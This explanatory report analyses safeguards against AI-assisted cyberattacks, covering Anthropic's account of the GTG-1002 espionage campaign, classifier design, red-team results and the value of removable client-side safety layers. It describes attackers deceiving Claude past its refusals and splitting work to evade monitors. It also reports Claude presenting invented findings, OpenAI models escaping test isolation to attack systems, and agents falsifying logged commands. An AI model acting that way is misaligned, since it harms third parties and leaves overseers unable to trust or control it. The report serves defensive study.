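In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state body was sponsoring it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

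The attackers had written a framework that ran several instances of Claude Code at once. It divided the campaign into tasks, recorded the results and used them to determine what to request next. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs, which the attackers connected to Claude through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. They also misled the model about the purpose of its work.

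Anthropic doesn't report any changes to Claude Code itself, and the attackers had little need to make them, because its permission prompts protect the user, and here the attackers were the users. Their framework also required a person's approval before it began exploiting a weakness or took data out of a network. This gave the operators control over the attack but didn't protect its victims.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of its requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. The estimate apparently leaves out building the framework, which could have taken considerable work.

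Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers used deception to get past Claude's trained refusals, and any real-time classifiers in place did not prevent some of the intrusions. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days it investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

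The attackers controlled all the software on their side but could not hide the volume of requests they sent to Anthropic. A slower group might have been harder to notice, but it would have lost part of the advantage of using an agent.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers questioned the report soon after it appeared. Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or fingerprints of the attackers' files, that defenders could use to check their systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other people could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the real aim was to frighten governments into restricting open-source models.

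Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publication. It had first claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the height of the attack, but changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That rate is much lower, though still faster than a person could work.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting Claude as capable and its own monitoring as effective. But it also disclosed that criminals had used its product successfully and that Claude had invented some of its findings. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the work Claude did or the link to China, because Anthropic has the records.

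Later tests make the general claim more plausible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an early version of Claude Opus 5 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, although it started with access to the network and faced no active defenders. Opus 5 came out ten months after the campaign, so the result doesn't show what Claude could do in September 2025.

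### Screening requests from any client

Anthropic's current safeguards against cyberattacks run on its own servers. According to the Opus 5 card, a small detector called a probe examines the model's internal signals in every conversation. If the probe flags something, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. An attacker's client can change the text it sends but cannot turn off either check.

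Two stages probably save computing power. If the probe flags 5% of all traffic, the second model has to read only one conversation in twenty. But the second model never reads anything the probe misses. If the probe caught 95% of harmful conversations and the second model confirmed 95% of those, the system would block about 90% of harmful conversations.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because these could enable large-scale abuse, of which GTG-1002's campaign is an example.

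To test Opus 5's safeguards, Anthropic used a version of a model without safety training as an automated attacker, which could make up to 400 calls to Opus 5 on each task. Like users of the Azure group's client, the attacker got feedback when a safeguard blocked a request. It could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Anthropic reports that the attacker's success rate was very low, similar to the rate against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

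Three outside companies also tried to get Opus 5 to complete harmful example tasks.

| Tester | Effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | One, using a method specific to that task |
| 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | None |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, 150 attempts per task | None |

These results are encouraging, but a state-sponsored group can spend much more than 100 hours on the problem. Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

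The safeguards matter more as models improve. With the safeguards off, Opus 5 wrote a complete working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts in a test based on the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.8 did so in 22. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the figures overstate the danger to people using Firefox. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch far more harmful activity than those on most earlier models. An attacker could avoid them by choosing Opus 4.8, but would get a much less capable assistant.

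### Different access for different customers

A filter that blocks every cyberattack will also block some legitimate security work. Anthropic sets strict limits for ordinary accounts and loosens them for customers it has checked. Through its Cyber Verification Program, defenders can apply to have blocks removed for work such as researching vulnerabilities. Companies can also apply for permission to do penetration testing, in which they attack a system with its owner's consent.

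Opus 5 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had restricted. Anthropic reasoned that people who have a program's source code are more often trying to fix it than attack it. The safeguards still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which people can run but not easily read. Anthropic accepts that this stops some innocent work. For example, a hospital might want to check an old program but have no source code because the program's maker has gone out of business.

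Anthropic tested the new limits on samples of customers' traffic. The classifiers blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did and caught nearly as many harmful requests. However, a language model labeled which samples were defensive, and some of its labels could be wrong.

Anthropic also uses real-time classifiers for content related to chemical and biological weapons, and controls which customers can get exemptions. Microsoft similarly lets only approved customers take full control of the content filters on Azure.

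These exemptions belong to an account and work with any client. That is convenient for a security team with its own harness, but it also makes an approved customer's credentials more valuable to a thief. Microsoft doesn't say whether any of the keys stolen in the Azure case came with weaker filters.

Azure customers can also give up some protection for speed by choosing to receive the model's output while the filters are still checking it. The filters still run on Microsoft's servers, but the user may see prohibited text before the filters flag it.

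### Reviewing accounts over time

A real-time filter checks one conversation, but a provider can also look for patterns in an account's activity. The complaint describes how Microsoft does this on Azure. Classifiers look for harmful content, and other software assesses how often it appears and how serious it is. Authorised employees may then examine the flagged material. If they confirm repeated abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft may suspend the account.

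This procedure works well when a company has a careless employee or a badly designed application. If a thief is using the company's key, the warning goes to the company. The company can replace the key, but a thief who has others can switch to one of those. Suspending the account may also stop the company's own programs.

GTG-1002's framework made its attacks harder to detect by splitting them into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. There might have been no good reason for a classifier to block any one task in isolation, and a stricter classifier would have blocked security testers doing the same things. Anthropic had to consider many requests together to recognise the attack, which is harder if the attacker spreads them across accounts.

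Reviewers also need records. Azure normally stores prompts and results for up to 30 days, but it stores neither when Microsoft lets a customer turn off abuse monitoring. Microsoft approves this for customers who handle confidential or legally regulated data and whose work seems unlikely to cause harm. A hospital may have good reasons to turn monitoring off, but if someone steals its credentials, investigators can't read the earlier requests, although real-time filters can still block individual ones.

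No provider sees everything an attacker does with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only the use of Claude, and Microsoft reviews what happens on Azure. If a group uses several companies' models, or reaches the same model through another cloud, each company may see only a small part of its activity. The companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did with industry partners after the espionage campaign, but one of them usually has to notice something first.

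People whose account is banned can open or steal another, or switch to an open-weight model on their own machines. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report on misuse of its models. An index of security research links more than 30 groups to that report.

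## How much a removable layer adds to defence in depth

Most providers use several safeguards, so that one may stop a request that gets past another. This approach is known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. A provider can run all of these on its own servers. A safeguard in the client is an extra layer that the user can remove, so its value depends on who removes it and on what the other layers would have caught anyway.

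### The usual formula

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it fails to stop. The usual estimate of the chance that a harmful request succeeds is the product of the layers' miss rates:

*P* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this calculation and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

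The formula assumes that every layer is present for every request. It also assumes that the layers fail independently, so a request that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. Testers could avoid assuming independence by measuring each layer only on the requests that earlier layers let through, but they normally test each layer separately.

Suppose people send 10,000 harmful requests to a coding agent. The model fails to refuse 20% of them, a check in the client misses half of what reaches it, and a classifier on the provider's server misses 10%. Through the official client, 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 100 requests succeed. Through a modified client without the check, 200 succeed.

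If 30% of the requests come through modified clients, 70 succeed through the official client and 60 through the modified ones, for a total of 130. The check still stops half of the requests it screens, but it screens only 70% of the traffic, so it is as effective as one that screens every request and misses 65%.

### Layers that fail together

Safeguards often miss the same requests. Ransomware described as a backup tool, for example, might get past both the model and the classifier. If the classifier misses half of what the model misses, instead of 10%, then 500 requests succeed through the official client and 1,000 through a modified one. Removing the check still doubles the number, but it now lets through 500 more requests instead of 100, so a removable layer matters most when the layers behind it are weak.

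The classifier need not have got worse overall for this to happen. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that examine the same request:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With miss rates of 20% and 10% and a correlation of zero, 2% of requests get past both layers, as in the original example. At the highest correlation these rates allow, about 0.67, 10% get past both, or 1,000 of the 10,000 requests. The classifier then misses only requests that the model has also missed, but it still stops half of what the model lets through. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits.

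The more layers there are, the more it can matter whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far such failures overlap, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang also paired one judge with fixed rules that matched the text of each action. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

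Earlier research found the same problem in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

In Yang's experiment, rules that match commands overlapped least with the judges. Coding agents usually run such rules in the client, so a fork that drops them might lose more protection than one would expect from their miss rate alone. But Yang found no proof of independence, and nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

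A client's written instructions are a different case because they work through the model. Anthropic's paired tests, described earlier, measured the model and the instructions together, so their results don't depend on assuming independence. Those tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to the instructions. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against adaptive attacks, including a system prompt that encouraged refusal. They couldn't distinguish the results with that prompt from those with no safeguard when the attack was tuned to defeat it. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training, so the result may not hold for current Claude models.

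They also found that testing each safeguard separately tended to underestimate how many attacks would get through the assembled system. A provider that wants to know what its client contributes would therefore have to attack the whole system with the client's restraints in place, then again without them.

This assumes that another safeguard remains after the client layer is removed. Suppose an employer's rule against agents editing the payments code exists only in the client. Nothing else would cause the model to refuse such an edit or the provider's classifier to block it. If the rule misses half of 10,000 forbidden requests, 5,000 succeed through the official client, and all 10,000 succeed once someone removes the rule.

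| Invented case, 10,000 forbidden requests | All through the official client | All through modified clients | 30% through modified clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 100 | 200 | 130 |
| Classifier misses half of what the model misses | 500 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Restriction exists only in the client | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |

### Who removes the layer

The last column treats people with modified clients as a random sample of those making forbidden requests, which they probably aren't. Someone who seriously plans to write malware has more reason to remove a restriction than someone who types a forbidden request out of curiosity.

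Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 requests in the first case come from casual users and 2,000 from determined ones. If 15% of the casual requests and 90% of the determined ones come through modified clients, the overall share is still 30%.

| Invented case | Succeed if nobody has the client check | Succeed with the check in official clients | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual requests | 160 | 92 | 68 |
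| Determined requests | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 130 | 70 |

The client check prevents 35% of successes overall but only 5% of those by determined users. A provider that reported only the average would overstate its protection against the people it most wants to stop. If a success by a determined user causes ten times as much harm as one by a casual user, the check reduces total harm by only about 16%.

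The example also favours the provider by assuming that determined users are no better than casual ones at getting past the model and the classifier.

### What the layer still does

Much misuse is casual, and a small obstacle may be enough to stop it. Downloadable models also have removable safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. But the skill required can fall quickly. Once one person has published a modified client, everyone else only has to find and install it, as happened with Claude Code within hours of the exposure.

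Removable layers are more dependable against accidents, because the user wants them to work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests that lacked the safeguards of its products, and compromised other organisations' systems as well as some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI then built a test of how readily its models attack systems they have no permission to touch. Gertler and colleagues report that this behaviour could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. They caution that the figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments and applies only to that test. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

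A client-held restraint can also delay attackers who leave it in place. In tests reported in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%. An extra layer that halved it would lower the attackers' success rate from 50% to 29% over ten attempts, but only from 97% to 82% over fifty. Attackers would then need more attempts, which would give the provider more chances to notice their accounts. An attacker who removes the layer before starting is delayed only by the time that takes.

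Removing the layer can also be evidence of intent, as with the employee who replaces her client to get around a company rule. For a provider, the evidence is weaker, because people also modify clients for privacy or convenience. Suppose the 10,000 harmful requests are among a million in total, and 5% of the innocent requests also come through modified clients. About 5.7% of the requests from modified clients would then be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those from the official client. That would justify a closer look at modified clients, but not a ban, since 94% of their requests would be innocent. The provider would also need to recognise a modified client, which is difficult without attestation.

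### Whether a safety case should count it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers who write one have to decide how much credit to give a safeguard that users can remove.

One view is that a removable layer should get no credit. This follows from Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be tamper-proof, and from MITRE's advice in CWE-602 to repeat every client-side security check on the server. OpenAI applied the same principle to gpt-oss when it trained away the model's refusals and judged the release by what the altered version could do. The advantage is that a leak or a popular fork cannot invalidate the safety argument.

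Giving a removable layer zero credit is wrong when the layer protects the user, as a sandbox does. It might also lead developers to put less effort into such protections.

A second view is that removable restraints should count as protection in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this in a related case. It says that when hosting sites take down a downloadable model, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, even though motivated people can still get copies. Li and colleagues take a similar position in practice, since they design harnesses as a defence and assume that the attacker cannot change them. In one of their tests, an attacker allowed 16 adaptive attempts per task succeeded on fewer than 18% of tasks.

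But the credit depends on how many people keep the layer, which the provider may not know and which can change overnight. A developer who claimed a 35% reduction in successful misuse when 30% of harmful requests came through modified clients would have to lower the claim to 10% if that share rose to 80%.

A safeguard's measured miss rate also depends on whether a permission prompt counts as a catch. In Yang's experiment, one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. If a client approves everything automatically, no person reviews the referrals, so only the higher figure is relevant.

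The third view is that providers shouldn't try to make the layer harder to remove, because locked clients harm user control, research and competition more than they improve safety. David Heinemeier Hansson and George Hotz come closest to this view, although they were objecting to Anthropic's block on rival harnesses rather than discussing safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the narrower claim that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a downloadable model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

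The invented example gives some support to this view. A perfect lock would reduce the 130 successes to 100. The provider could get the same result by lowering the classifier's miss rate from 10% to about 7.7%, and users could keep their modified clients. But if the classifier misses half of what the model misses, its miss rate would have to fall from 50% to about 38%, which may be much harder. A lock would also have the limits described earlier for attestation, which cannot stop misuse through the official client.

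Nobody has measured both the drawbacks and the benefits of locking a client, so the third view still depends on a judgement of how much these freedoms are worth. The first two are easier to reconcile, because a developer can count a client-held restraint towards the case that ordinary users are safe from accidents without counting it towards the case that a determined attacker cannot get help with a weapon.

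### Who answers for a modified system

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring this kind of accounting for the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it or some other means to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission would begin enforcement.

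The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. When signatories judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Their safeguards must also be robust enough against attack, given how they release and distribute the model. A developer that relied heavily on instructions in a downloadable client would struggle to meet that standard for serious misuse.

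The chapter applies to models rather than complete AI systems, but because other software can affect how well a model's safeguards work, signatories should consider such software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They also have to report the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold, and update the report if the way the model is built into other systems changes materially. If a developer's argument had depended on a restraint in the client, the spread of a fork without that restraint would probably be a reason to update the report.

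The duties apply only to the developer that signed the Code. The Code encourages signatories to cooperate with people who modify their models or build products on them, for instance through agreements to share information. Such an agreement is plausible with a company that sells a coding tool, but not with the anonymous maker of a fork with the safeguards removed.

Developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises 12 of them. Most link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and under some, the developer will stop work or withhold the model in the most serious cases. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, lists prompt filtering, real-time monitoring and access controls, which a provider can run on its servers. The summary does not distinguish safeguards that users can remove from those they cannot.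 The frameworks it covers are early versions. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were all dated between April and September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. A modified client raises the same question in a milder form, because the provider still handles each request and can close the account. Responsibility might fall on the person who made the request, the person who removed the restriction, the company that accepted the request, or several of them.

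Working out what happened would require a record of which harness was running and how someone had changed it. Gertler and colleagues found no enacted law that prescribes a common record of this kind. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but those duties don't cover every coding agent. A log kept by the harness may also be unreliable. An independent investigation of OpenAI's July incident found that in about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had made some recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. Like Shah and Kathrotia, Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping such records where the agent cannot write to them, which means off the user's machine if the user controls all of it.
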